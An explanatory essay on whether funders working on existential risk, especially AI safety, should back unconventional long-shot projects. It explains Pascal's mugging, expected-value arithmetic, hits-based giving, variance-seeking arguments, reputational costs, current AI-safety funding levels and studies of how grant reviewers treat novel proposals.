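# Whether existential-risk funders should back unconventional long shots, and how to tell a long shot from Pascal's mugging

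## What a long shot is and what Pascal's mugging is

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen even if people survive. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, the philosopher Toby Ord gave the example of a "world in chains", where a totalitarian regime takes global power and constrains people's lives so much that humanity may never escape. Some foundations and private donors fund work meant to reduce existential risks.

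Much of that work is familiar, such as research or policy advocacy. But funders occasionally receive an odd proposal that will almost certainly fail and would matter enormously if it succeeded. Suppose an engineer asks for $1 million to design a sealed settlement whose inhabitants could repopulate the Earth after a pandemic had killed everyone outside. Should a funder ever back such a proposal? If so, how can the funder tell a sound gamble from an argument that could be used to justify funding anything?

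The engineer's proposal is unconventional, it is unlikely to work, and its payoff would be very large. These are separate properties, though people who discuss risky philanthropy often treat them as one. An unconventional approach is a project that most funders and experts in the field would not think of funding. That describes their opinions and doesn't settle how likely the project is to work. *Hits-Based Giving*, in which the large grant-maker Coefficient Giving explains why it accepts frequent failure, gives the example of a programme on farm animals that began in 2016. Philanthropists had largely ignored the subject. The grant-maker paid charities to press food companies to drop the worst forms of confinement, and within a few years more than 2,700 companies had made cage-free commitments. One success doesn't establish what the odds were in 2016, but the neglect of the subject was not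 evidence that they were tiny.

Conventional projects, for their part, often fail. After COVID-19 the same organisation backed advocacy for pandemic preparedness, hardly an eccentric cause at the time, and most of the government funding that advocates hoped for never came. The payoff is a separate matter again: a museum of doorknobs might be both unconventional and likely to fail, with nothing much at stake either way. (Coefficient Giving picked its own examples, with hindsight, so they are no guide to how often strange projects succeed.)

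A long shot is a project very likely to achieve nothing, which a funder backs because success would be worth a great deal. It need not be strange. To compare it with a safe grant the funder needs a common measure, and the usual one is expected value: the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Coefficient Giving illustrates the idea with two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent exactly 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. Its expected value is

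0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 deaths prevented,

and the organisation regards the two grants as equally promising. It adds that real decisions rarely allow such a clean calculation, that its models and intuitions probably err towards optimism, and that failed bets have costs of their own. In practice these can be reasons to take the safer grant.

But the rule sets no minimum probability. A 1% chance of preventing 50,000 deaths also has an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, and so does a one-in-a-million chance of preventing 500 million. Pascal's mugging is the extreme case, where the probability is tiny but the possible payoff is so large that the expected value is still high.

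### The mugger's offer

Pascal's mugging is a case in which someone claims a payoff so large that it outweighs any doubt about whether it will come. The name comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a blog post in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows denote repeated exponentiation. 3↑↑3 is 3^(3^3), or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many 3s. The stranger's number has one more arrow and is far larger than 3↑↑↑3.

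Two years later, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the problem into a three-page dialogue in the journal *Analysis*, *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), which makes the mechanism easier to see. A mugger who forgot to bring a gun tries to talk Blaise Pascal out of his wallet, at first by promising money. Pascal allows perhaps a 1-in-1,000 chance that the man would come back tomorrow with ten times the wallet's contents, so the mugger promises 2,000 times instead. Pascal refuses with good reason, because the larger promise is less likely to be kept. He thinks a stranger is much less likely to hand over 20,000 livres than 100, and he doubts that this one even has that much.

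So the mugger changes the order of the questions. He now claims magical powers that can deliver any finite amount of happiness. Before he names a prize, he asks how likely it is that he has these powers and would also use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal answers one in 10 quadrillion (a quadrillion is 10¹⁵). Only then does the mugger do the arithmetic. The ten livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal. At Pascal's own odds, a prize of 10 quadrillion happy days is worth one expected day, which would make the exchange fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion:

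1,000 quadrillion × (1 ÷ 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 99 happy days.

Pascal admits that he can see no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

The argument doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Let *p* be the probability that the payoff comes, *V* its size and *c* the cost of accepting. By expected value, the offer is worth taking whenever *V* is greater than *c*/*p*. For any fixed *p* above zero, some finite *V* is large enough, and the mugger chooses *V*. Earlier in the conversation, Pascal also committed himself to the view that 2,000 happy days are exactly twice as good as 1,000, with no upper limit on the value of additional days, and to having no aversion to risk. Both commitments are open to dispute, but anyone who holds them can easily justify accepting the offer by expected value.

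Letting *p* fall as *V* rises, as Pascal did with the livres, would work if *p* fell fast enough. A prize ten times as large would have to be at most a tenth as probable. Yudkowsky worried that a consistent reasoner might not be justified in lowering *p* that fast. Solomonoff induction, a formal version of the principle that simpler explanations deserve more belief, assigns a hypothesis a probability that halves with every extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. Some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. If one more arrow adds eight bits to the program, it divides the probability by 256, but it raises the number of victims from 7.6 trillion to the tower of exponents, an increase of far more than 256 times.

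Yudkowsky had in mind an artificial intelligence that reasons this way, since such remote possibilities could override everything else in its calculations. He wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than give up the five dollars, and he left the problem open.

The change from Yudkowsky's threat to Bostrom's promise matters to funders. A 2010 post, *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, observes that the threat loses its force if a person commits in advance to ignore all blackmail and to accept only trades that create value overall. That policy doesn't help against Bostrom's mugger, who is offering a trade, as is anyone who submits a grant proposal.

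### How the mugging differs from Pascal's wager

The historical Pascal, a French mathematician of the seventeenth century, argued that a person who cannot know whether God exists should wager that he does, because that is the better bet. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* sets the argument out as a table of utilities, where *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ can be any finite numbers:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
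|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | *f*₁ |
| Wager against God | *f*₂ | *f*₃ |

Let *p* be any probability of God's existence above zero. The expected utility of wagering for God is ∞ × *p* + *f*₁ × (1 − *p*), which is infinite, while that of wagering against God is finite, so the size of *p* doesn't affect the comparison. It does matter in the mugging, because the mugger has to keep his finite offer above *c*/*p*. Bostrom's Pascal hopes that he has merely got confused about infinity, but the mugger assures him that his own powers are "strictly finite".

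The mugger offers a finite prize, 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so several well-known objections to Pascal's wager don't apply. Some philosophers find the whole notion of infinite utility suspect. Others have noticed that if wagering for God has infinite expected utility, so does tossing a coin and wagering for God only on heads, because half of infinity is still infinity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even ignoring the argument and going for a hamburger has infinite expected utility, given some small chance that the diner ends up a believer anyway. The wager then gives no reason to prefer belief to these alternatives. With a finite prize, tossing a coin to decide whether to pay the mugger halves the expected gain, so paying outright has higher expected utility.

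Diderot raised the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager when he remarked that an imam could reason the same way. If rival gods all offer infinite rewards, one can argue that the rewards cancel out. The payoffs in Pascal's mugging are finite, so they cancel only if the sums on each side match exactly. Any small difference, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, outweighs every ordinary consideration.

A strict atheist who assigns God's existence a probability of exactly zero can reject Pascal's wager despite its infinite payoff. Pascal could refuse the mugger's finite payoff in the same way and keep his wallet. But a funder can hardly assign zero probability to the engineer's settlement, which is improbable but breaks no law of logic or nature.

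### From the mugger to the grant proposal

Sober estimates of the future can also produce numbers large enough for a mugging. In a 2013 article, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom used an estimate that a future civilisation originating on Earth might support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. He concluded that even if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being correct, lowering existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point has an expected value a hundred billion times that of a billion human lives (quoted in Tarsney 2019, *Exceeding Expectations*).

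The steps are easy to check. One billionth of one billionth is 10⁻¹⁸, and one percentage point is 10⁻², so the reduction in risk is 10⁻²⁰. Then

10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ expected lives.

Bostrom's sentence puts the result at a hundred billion times a billion, or 10²⁰. His inputs, as Tarsney quotes them, give a result ten billion times larger. The lower figure understates his own case, and the discrepancy does not change his conclusion, which suggests that the conclusion depends little on getting the numbers right.

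The sum depends on counting people who would otherwise never exist, and on counting them equally with people now alive. Someone who rejects that assumption will get a figure far below 10³⁰. The sum also uses the grant's marginal contribution, which is how much that one grant changes the probability of a good outcome. A catastrophe may be quite likely even if $1 million barely changes its probability, and a proposal starts to resemble a mugging only when that change is tiny.

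Tarsney, a philosopher who also worked at Oxford, thinks the finite case matters more in practice than the paradoxes of infinity, because people who want to do good already face it. A donor can support public health in poor countries, which is fairly likely to do a moderately large amount of good, or work on existential risk, which has a much smaller chance of doing far more. Naively maximizing expected value seems to require the second choice even when the chance of success is around 10⁻³⁰. Tarsney's intuition, which he thinks others share, is that choosing the long shot is not irrational, but that nobody is rationally required to give up a high probability of doing significant good for it.

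*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Dylan Balfour, 2021) combines the two problems in a new dialogue. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague, and that the brewery behind the local ale also makes the only vaccine. The brewery is £2 short on its electricity bill, so humanity will survive if the descendant buys the stranger a pint. The descendant gives the plot a probability of one in a billion and, if the plot is real, gives the story about the pint one in a million, for a combined probability of one in a quadrillion. The future at stake is ten quadrillion lives on Earth alone, which is modest by Bostrom's standards, so the pint saves ten expected lives. The descendant objects that humanity is 99% likely to go extinct later anyway. The stranger divides by a hundred, which leaves a tenth of an expected life, still worth far more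 than the price of a pint.

This version involves no magic. Worse, Balfour's mugger argues that the same reasoning applies to every act, whether or not a stranger is involved. One route to the shops passes a diplomatic building, and Pascal might run over an envoy who was about to secure peace. Pascal replies that he can invent an equally silly story in favour of that route. The mugger agrees, but says that two silly stories need not be equally probable, so even the smallest difference in probability should decide which route Pascal takes.

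People have made the argument to funders in earnest. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the organisation that is now Coefficient Giving, met many supporters of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from AI. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of them argued that MIRI's goal was so important that even an "infinitesimal chance of success" would make it the best charity. He rejected the argument. Dylan Matthews, a journalist at *Vox*, heard a similar argument during a weekend of talks about charity at Google, that a minute increase in the odds that 10⁵² future people will exist saves more lives than fighting poverty ever could. The blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) quotes his response: "you could use this logic to defend just about anything."

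Scott Alexander's reply to Matthews, *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), agrees with much of this but identifies the probabilities as the problem. A donation to an AI-risk charity that cuts the odds of doom by 10⁻¹⁷ saves an expected 10³⁵ lives, while one that cuts them by 10⁻⁶⁵ saves an expected ten-trillionth of a life and is a waste of money. The argument works only for someone who can tell these two cases apart, and Alexander has no confidence that anyone understands the risks that precisely.

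Bostrom's estimate, after the 1% allowance for error, leaves 10⁵⁰ expected lives at stake. Coefficient Giving's safe grant prevents 500 deaths for $1 million. By expected value alone, the engineer's sealed settlement is the better grant if the same money lowers existential risk, on balance, by more than 5 × 10⁻⁴⁸. Nobody could show that the settlement, or even a poetry prize, falls short of that figure, so if Bostrom's estimate justifies funding the settlement, it could justify funding almost anything.

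## Arguments for and against giving long shots more money

Funders who back long shots usually argue from ordinary philanthropy, where a few grants seem to have done most of the good. They seldom rely on a calculation like Bostrom's. People who think human extinction is likely and close also argue that someone who is about to lose should take bigger gambles.

### Hits-based giving

Karnofsky set out the usual argument for long shots in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He wrote that the organisation would support work with a more than 90% chance of failure if its expected value was high enough, and he suspected that much of the best philanthropy is likely to fail. Under this approach, which he called hits-based giving, a funder backs many projects that will probably fail and expects a few large successes to make up for the rest, as venture capitalists do with start-ups.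 If one success does 50 times as much good as a reliable grant of the same size, the fund can have 49 complete failures for each success and still do as much good as a fund that makes only reliable grants.

Karnofsky found some encouragement in historical examples, including the early research behind the contraceptive pill, which a single philanthropist paid for. He acknowledged that he didn't know how many failures there were for each famous success. He also chose his examples for the size of their effects, without asking whether the effects were good. That omission matters less for a venture capitalist, who can at worst lose the money, than for an existential-risk funder, whose grant might increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

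Philanthropists are also unusually free to take risks. Governments have to justify their spending to voters, and companies have to make a profit. A foundation usually has less money than either, but it can pay for an idea that appeals to almost nobody and wait decades for a result. Coefficient Giving adds that fewer funders compete to back such ideas. An idea with strong evidence, expert support and obvious appeal has probably found money already, so the best remaining opportunities often look odd or uncertain.

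But an idea may lack funders because it is bad. Suppose that 5 of 100 odd proposals are good. Three funders review them in turn, and each independently rejects half of the good proposals it sees and 90% of the bad ones. About 70 proposals remain unfunded, and the chance that any one of them is good has fallen from 5% to 0.9%. If the three funders had rejected everything odd without reading it, the chance would still be 5%. So a funder considering a neglected idea needs to know whether other people examined it or just dismissed it for seeming odd. Karnofsky warned that a funder with a superficial understanding of a field will tend to pick projects that others turned down for good reasons. He recommended studying the field deeply or trusting someone who had.

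Karnofsky spent much of the essay on rules he was prepared to drop, asking whether each would have discouraged the greatest successes he could imagine. By that test, a funder shouldn't insist on strong evidence, a high chance of success, expert agreement or even being able to justify a grant fully in writing. He also declined to bar his friends from advising him or seeking grants, because they included some of the people whose opinions he valued most. The test is lopsided because it counts the great successes a rule would have blocked but not the bad projects it would have stopped. Karnofsky conceded that a funder who worked this way would often look overconfident and underinformed, and would risk being both.

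Coefficient Giving's current statement restores some of the discipline. The organisation still doesn't require strong evidence, but it won't fund a project if it isn't sure what success would look like. It looks for people with good track records, and its staff forecast the odds of success and check how their forecasts turn out. The engineer with the sealed settlement would struggle to meet these standards, because nobody has a track record of repopulating the Earth and the forecast couldn't be checked until everyone outside the settlement had died.

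Hits-based giving also depends on some grants succeeding. A fund that makes 20 independent grants, each with a 10% chance of success, has an 88% chance of at least one success. If each grant has a 1% chance, the figure drops to 18%. At one in a million it is 0.002%, and the fund could make 20 grants a year for centuries without learning whether its estimates were right. Karnofsky's case is therefore persuasive for projects with odds of one in ten or one in a hundred, but it lends little support to projects with odds close to those in a Pascal's mugging.

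### Gambling when the odds are bad

Existential risk also differs from venture capital in that a venture capitalist adds up the profits from separate companies, while humanity either survives or doesn't. In 2026 some people in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, argued that this is a reason to fund strange projects. They think that extinction is the likely outcome and that most current safety work won't prevent it. Their suggestions include buying up the scarce equipment that AI development depends on, protecting and relocating whistleblowers, working through religious groups, and increasing human intelligence. Even if most of these projects would achieve nothing, their results should vary more than those of ordinary projects, and a few could turn out extremely well or extremely badly. They argue that a bad result would matter little if humanity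 is going to die out anyway.

A simple model makes it possible to check this. Suppose humanity survives only if the total effect of all safety work, *X*, exceeds a threshold *T*. Let *X* follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, which measures how widely the results spread around the mean. The chance of survival is then

P(*X* > *T*) = 1 − Φ((*T* − *m*) ÷ *s*),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Compare an ordinary portfolio, with *s* = 1, to an unconventional one with the same mean and *s* = 1.5.

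| Threshold | Survival, ordinary portfolio | Survival, unconventional portfolio | Change in the unconventional mean that would make the two equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 above the mean | 0.1% | 2.3% | 1.5 lower |
| 1 above the mean | 15.9% | 25.2% | 0.5 lower |
| At the mean | 50% | 50% | none |
| 1 below the mean | 84.1% | 74.8% | 0.5 higher |

People have a reason to want more variance only if they expect humanity to fail on its present course. If the threshold for survival is 3 units above the mean, ordinary work has almost no chance of reaching it, and the wider spread makes survival about 17 times as likely. But humanity will probably survive if the threshold is 1 unit below the mean, and the wider spread then lowers the chance of survival by more than nine percentage points.

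The last column shows how much worse the unconventional projects could be on average before they lost their advantage. The limit is 1.5 units for an extreme pessimist, but only 0.5 for someone who gives humanity a 16% chance. Nobody has measured the average for either kind of project. The model also treats every outcome below the threshold as equally bad, although extinction in 2060 would give people now alive 30 more years than extinction in 2030.

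Funders need to appeal to variance only for long shots that might make things worse, or that use money and people who would otherwise have done some good, because any other long shot raises the mean outcome.

Spreading money over many unconventional projects reduces variance if their results are independent, because good and bad results offset each other. Dividing a fund equally among 16 similar projects cuts the standard deviation of the total result to a quarter of what it would be if one project got everything. A pessimist who wants variance should therefore put all the money into one project. Spreading the money makes sense, however, if a single success would be enough to save humanity and smaller grants don't ruin each project's chances. In that case, 20 independent projects with a 1% chance each give an 18% chance of at least one success.

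One critic of the argument noted that a pessimist who gives a 5% chance of survival could mean that the situation is nearly hopeless and only something extraordinary will help. The pessimist could also mean that there is a 5% chance that the danger is smaller than it looks, because AI turns out to be easy to control or governments regulate it in time. In that case, survival would most likely come from ordinary efforts, which unconventional projects might undermine.

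In the same model, whether this objection succeeds depends on how high the threshold is. Suppose there is a 95% chance of a hard world, where the threshold is 3 units above the mean, and a 5% chance of an easy world, where it is 1 unit below. The ordinary portfolio then gives a 4.3% chance of survival and the unconventional one 5.9%, so the unconventional portfolio is better overall even though it lowers the chance of survival in the easy world. If the threshold in the hard world is 5 units above the mean instead, the figures become 4.2% and 3.8%, and the ordinary portfolio is better. The objection therefore works if the hard world is so hard that even unconventional projects almost never save it, which is how many pessimists describe the problem of controlling AI.

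### Planning on convenient assumptions

Yudkowsky is among the most pessimistic people in AI safety, yet he warned against betting on unlikely schemes. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (Ladish, 2022) summarizes what he wrote in April of that year. In this summary, Yudkowsky holds that humanity is very likely doomed because nobody has a plausible strategy for making advanced AI safe, but that people should still try to raise the log odds of survival. He called this frame of mind "dying with dignity".

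The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Doubling the odds adds the same amount to the log odds whether the chance of survival rises from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 50% to 67%. Yudkowsky wanted a measure that would keep people working when their efforts barely changed the probability. A funder has to be careful with it, because the second improvement adds about 170 times as much probability of survival as the first. But if grants start from the same chance of survival, ranking them by log odds gives the same order as ranking them by added probability.

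Yudkowsky objected to desperate schemes because of how people come to believe in them. Someone invents a plan that works only if an unlikely assumption holds. Believing that everyone will die otherwise, the person decides to act as though the assumption were true. Then another obstacle appears, and the person makes another assumption. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who did this repeatedly would soon be planning for a world that bore little resemblance to the real one. He also thought that if something unexpected gave humanity a chance, the people best placed to use it would be those who had kept an accurate picture of their situation.

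Applicants can greatly overstate the value of a grant by assuming that the rest of their plan will work. If a plan needs five independent things to go right, each with a 20% chance, it has a 0.032% chance of success. A grant that raises one of the five from 20% to 40% doubles this to 0.064%, a gain of 0.032 percentage points. An applicant who assumes that the other four will go right could claim a gain of 20 percentage points, which is 625 times too high.

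Ladish agreed with Yudkowsky about the strategy but found his slogan demoralising. He preferred "play to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly looks for the few cards that could still win the game, called outs, and plays as if one of them will come up, while knowing that defeat remains likely. Ladish did not want people to pick an improbable scheme and pretend that it would work, and he thought they might have to spend most of their time searching for outs. But he saw nothing wrong with working on one necessary part of a larger plan even if the other parts looked unlikely to succeed. In the example above, that means doing the work for a gain of 0.032 points, without claiming a gain of 20.

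Several readers doubted the comparison with cards. A Magic player can list the cards left in the deck, but someone trying to prevent a catastrophe doesn't know all the ways humanity might survive, and may ruin an unnoticed one while pursuing another. One reader imagined a hundred people playing to their outs without shared leadership, and expected them to undermine one another. Another pointed out that it is much easier to devise a plan that does great damage than one that solves the problem. If so, strange projects probably have a lower mean value than ordinary ones, contrary to the assumption behind the argument from variance.

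Ladish accepted some of this, but answered that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, citing Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. That offers little reassurance if a funder gives such people money and competent staff. His stronger point was that too few people were trying to come up with good plans. A leading researcher had told him they had lost motivation from constantly hearing that every plan would fail.

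A small exercise with a puzzle game suggests how hard it is to tell a real chance of success from an imagined one. Players of *Baba Is You* normally learn how a level works by moving objects around, but a workshop organiser asked three junior AI safety researchers, in separate sessions, to write a complete plan before making any move and to assign a probability to each step. All three decided that their level was impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true. Each gave the assumption about a 70% chance, tried the plan and failed, then did the same with a new assumption. One researcher eventually lowered the estimate to 60%, but all nine of the group's predictions were wrong. If the probabilities had been accurate and the attempts independent, the chance of nine failures would have been about 1 in 40,000.

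A second group of young participants, with a different organiser, had similar results. A later group that included more experienced people did better. One of them solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had given a suitably low estimate of their chances. A third gave even odds on each of three attempts, failed every time, and was surprised by where the mistakes were.

This was an informal exercise with a handful of people, and the game's designer made the puzzles counterintuitive on purpose. The players also had one good reason for optimism, because they knew each level had a solution, so if every other route really was closed, the remaining one had to work. But they wrongly thought they had ruled out the other routes. A funder is in a worse position, because a given existential risk may have no affordable solution, and an applicant's claim that "nothing else will work"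 is weak evidence that the proposal will.

Pessimists can make convenient assumptions too. One supporter of strange projects suggests imagining that it is 2029 and AI has advanced very quickly, then asking whether one's activities in 2026 look sane. This is a fair test of complacency, but it assumes the future in which drastic measures look best. A funder should also imagine a 2029 in which progress was slower, ordinary regulation was starting to work, and a reckless project had discredited the people behind it.

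### Harm to other people's reputations

Supporters of strange projects respond to worries about the field's reputation by arguing that protecting it matters little if humanity will probably die out either way.

That answer ignores the remaining chance of survival. Suppose ordinary work gives humanity a 5% chance. A strange project adds a tenth of a percentage point, but its bad publicity makes regulators less willing to listen to everyone else, which takes away half a point. The loss is five times the gain. These numbers are invented, and a funder might reasonably expect much less damage from most odd projects. But the damage still matters even if extinction is likely, and most of it falls on other organisations, which had no say in the grant.

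A funder who avoids all controversy will miss good projects. Karnofsky noted that every great success in his essay involved some controversy, and he thought the contraceptive pill mattered so much partly because controversy had kept other funders away. But opposition to a project's goal is different from disgust at its methods. People objected to the pill because of what it would let women do. A campaign of psychological warfare against an AI company, which one of Ladish's readers gave as an example of being too clever, would give people a reason to distrust anyone associated with it.

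Rules against disreputable behaviour can go too far. Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, helped build the grant process of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a large funder of work on existential risk. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* (2026), he told Austin Chen, the founder of the grant platform Manifund, that SFF permanently bans applicants who do anything remotely like advocating violence, even if they only tell a joke in which a fictional character does so. He thinks the rule frightens people out of speaking freely and invites political attacks. SFF has an obvious reason to keep its distance from violence, since one attack by a grantee could harm dozens of other groups, but it is harder to see why it needs to ban people for jokes of this kind. Habryka is starting his own grant process, which gives him some interest in criticising SFF's.

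Conventional grants can damage reputations too. *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026), an article on the news site Transformer, reported a warning that safety groups which accept money from employees of the AI company Anthropic could look like a lobbying arm for its shareholders. The article also recalled the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which hurt charities that had counted on grants from its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. His fraud would have hurt those charities however sensible their projects were.

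### Whether unconventional projects lack money

If good unconventional projects already find funders, there is less reason to set aside money for them. EA Funds makes grants within effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible per dollar. One of its managers once denied that there was a shortage of funding for such projects. The manager knew of no grant that EA Funds had rejected for being weird and said it could easily refer such applicants to private donors. Some good ideas might never reach EA Funds, but in that case the obstacle would be a lack of information.

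In its denial, EA Funds said it was happy to support weird things "that make sense", but its own managers decided what made sense. One reply was that every group has ideas it finds too strange, and that small donors should look for projects that might embarrass the movement's largest funder. The example was charter cities, which are new towns with their own laws, often built in poor countries with money from rich ones. Researchers had warned that the charge of neocolonialism would make such cities less appealing whether or not it was justified. An EA Funds manager answered that the fund wouldn't worry about funding charter cities and that its staff just hadn't been excited by them. A rejected applicant would find it hard to tell whether the managers were unexcited by the project or worried about embarrassment.

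Some critics have since accused Coefficient Giving of avoiding groups that are controversial or politically awkward, which would be far from what Karnofsky advised in 2016. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. According to Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, she has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Elmore has a stake in the matter, and a refusal alone doesn't show the reason for it. Others in the field have replied that there are few promising projects to choose from.

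Supporters of strange projects also point out that grant-makers were slow to take seriously the possibility that very capable AI would arrive soon, then slow to fund work on AI policy, and then slow to fund protest. They think strange projects are next in this pattern. The pattern would be stronger evidence if someone had also counted the ideas that grant-makers were right to ignore.

Some of the suggested projects already have funders or resemble existing work. Whistleblowers can already get safe housing, and charities offer them psychological support. A few groups work with churches. One researcher failed to raise money for messages that would explain to future AI systems why humans are worth preserving. Another commenter replied that Anthropic does something similar when it trains its models on a written set of principles.

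The amount of money in AI safety has meanwhile grown very quickly. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) gives figures for the main grant-makers, many of them best guesses:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
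| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |

Including three smaller funders for which the bulletin has figures for both years, the total rises from about $540 million in the first year to nearly $1.8 billion in the second, with some double counting. Much more may follow, since Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which Transformer valued at about $38 billion in March 2026.

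This growth affects the case for long shots in two ways. Funders usually support the proposals they like best first, so as their budgets grow, the last grants they make get weaker. A long shot then has less to beat. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) makes a similar point when it claims that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000. (Manifund was raising money for part-time grant-makers at the time.)

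But good projects may be scarcer than money. Chen said that when funding is plentiful, organisations, people and ideas run short, and in *Sixteen schemes for AI safety* (2026) he named hiring as the top problem for most safety organisations. He offered 16 ideas of his own, including a Nobel-style prize for AI safety and a union for employees of AI companies, and warned that some were "completely harebrained", but did not say which. Scott Alexander, who ran a grant round some years earlier, reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 198* that he had about 100 applications, plenty of offers to help pay for grants, and relatively few really good ideas.

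An unknown person who needs $20,000 to find out whether a strange idea is feasible may struggle to find a suitable funder, even in a field with billions to spend. Coefficient Giving's listed AI safety grants for 2025 averaged about $1.8 million, and it usually finds recipients through its own research. Manifund's averaged about $26,000. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes the same gap, and the grantmaking.ai team has responded with a $1 million round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000.

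In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a Manifund grant-maker wrote that AI safety needs a home for "weird ideas" and worried that PIBBSS, a research organisation that had provided one, was moving towards more mainstream work. The grant-maker also admitted not knowing how to evaluate speculative research and preferred to leave that to experts.

Political work is another exception. American charities can do only limited lobbying with tax-deductible donations, and *We need unhobbled donors* reports that money without this restriction is hard to find and that the largest funders will probably not supply it. Habryka told Chen that in its last round, SFF had blocked the fast grants that about 25 advocacy groups were relying on, delaying between $3 million and $10 million. Lobbying and protest are fairly ordinary activities, and these groups may have better odds than many technical projects. They lack money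 largely because of the law and funders' caution.

Most of the new money also has similar origins. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a model of future donations, bases its main estimate on two sources, the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and the wealth of Anthropic's founders. The Next Web traces the money to a handful of companies. Donors who made their fortunes in the same industry, know the same people and take the same advice may well find the same proposals too odd to consider. If they all reject a proposal, an outside funder has weaker evidence against it than if the same number of independent donors had rejected it.

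However, unconventional projects need people as well as money. If hiring is the main constraint, then when an engineer spends three years designing a sealed settlement, some other safety project has to do without one.

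## What past high-risk funding achieved

The best evidence on risky funding comes from science, where researchers can compare large numbers of projects and see which results other scientists later used. There is less evidence on philanthropy, and even less on existential-risk grants.

### Scientists with room to fail

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, gives the biomedical scientists it appoints a lot of freedom to experiment, tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success. Grantees of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, face short review cycles, have to say in advance what they will deliver, and may well lose their funding if they fail. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared the careers of the two groups.

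HHMI picks promising people, who would probably have done well anyway. The researchers dealt with this in two ways. They gave more weight to NIH scientists whose records resembled those of HHMI appointees, and they compared how much each group's output changed over time. Suppose that HHMI scientists went from two highly cited papers a year to four after their appointment, while similar NIH scientists went from two to three over the same period. The estimated effect of HHMI would then be one extra paper a year. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

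HHMI investigators produced high-impact articles at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished NIH scientists, and their research moved in new directions. But HHMI's selectors may have noticed talent that didn't show in the scientists' records, which weighting can't correct for. The comparison also covers everything HHMI does differently, so tolerance of failure may explain only part of the result. Because these scientists had already done impressive work, the study is a good reason to give a strong researcher several years without fixed deliverables, but a much weaker reason to fund an unknown engineer with plans for a sealed settlement.

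### How reviewers treat novel proposals

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) examined whether experts mark down proposals for being unusual, using a real grant competition at an American medical school. Scientists submitted 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related disease. The best 12 won $2,500 each and a better chance at a share of $1 million in later grants. The organisers randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 accomplished researchers, who gave a total of 2,130 scores on a scale from 1 to 10. The reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

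To measure novelty, the team had a librarian describe each proposal with standard medical keywords, about 12 on average. They then calculated the share of each proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of some 21 million articles. After adjusting for the topic, the author's record and features of the text, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score about 2.7 points lower than the least novel. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

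The 2.7-point penalty is about one standard deviation of all the scores, but it depends heavily on the adjustments. Without them, the difference was only 0.25 points with a standard error of 0.20, which is hard to distinguish from zero. The adjusted estimate also uses just 689 of the 2,130 scores, because the team had full information only on authors from the host university. At about 14 scores per proposal, that is roughly 49 proposals, which is a small sample for so many adjustments. An earlier version, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), reported that one standard deviation more novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points.

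Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a simpler explanation, that highly novel proposals are worse on average. Randomly assigning reviewers doesn't help, since a proposal is equally novel whoever reads it.

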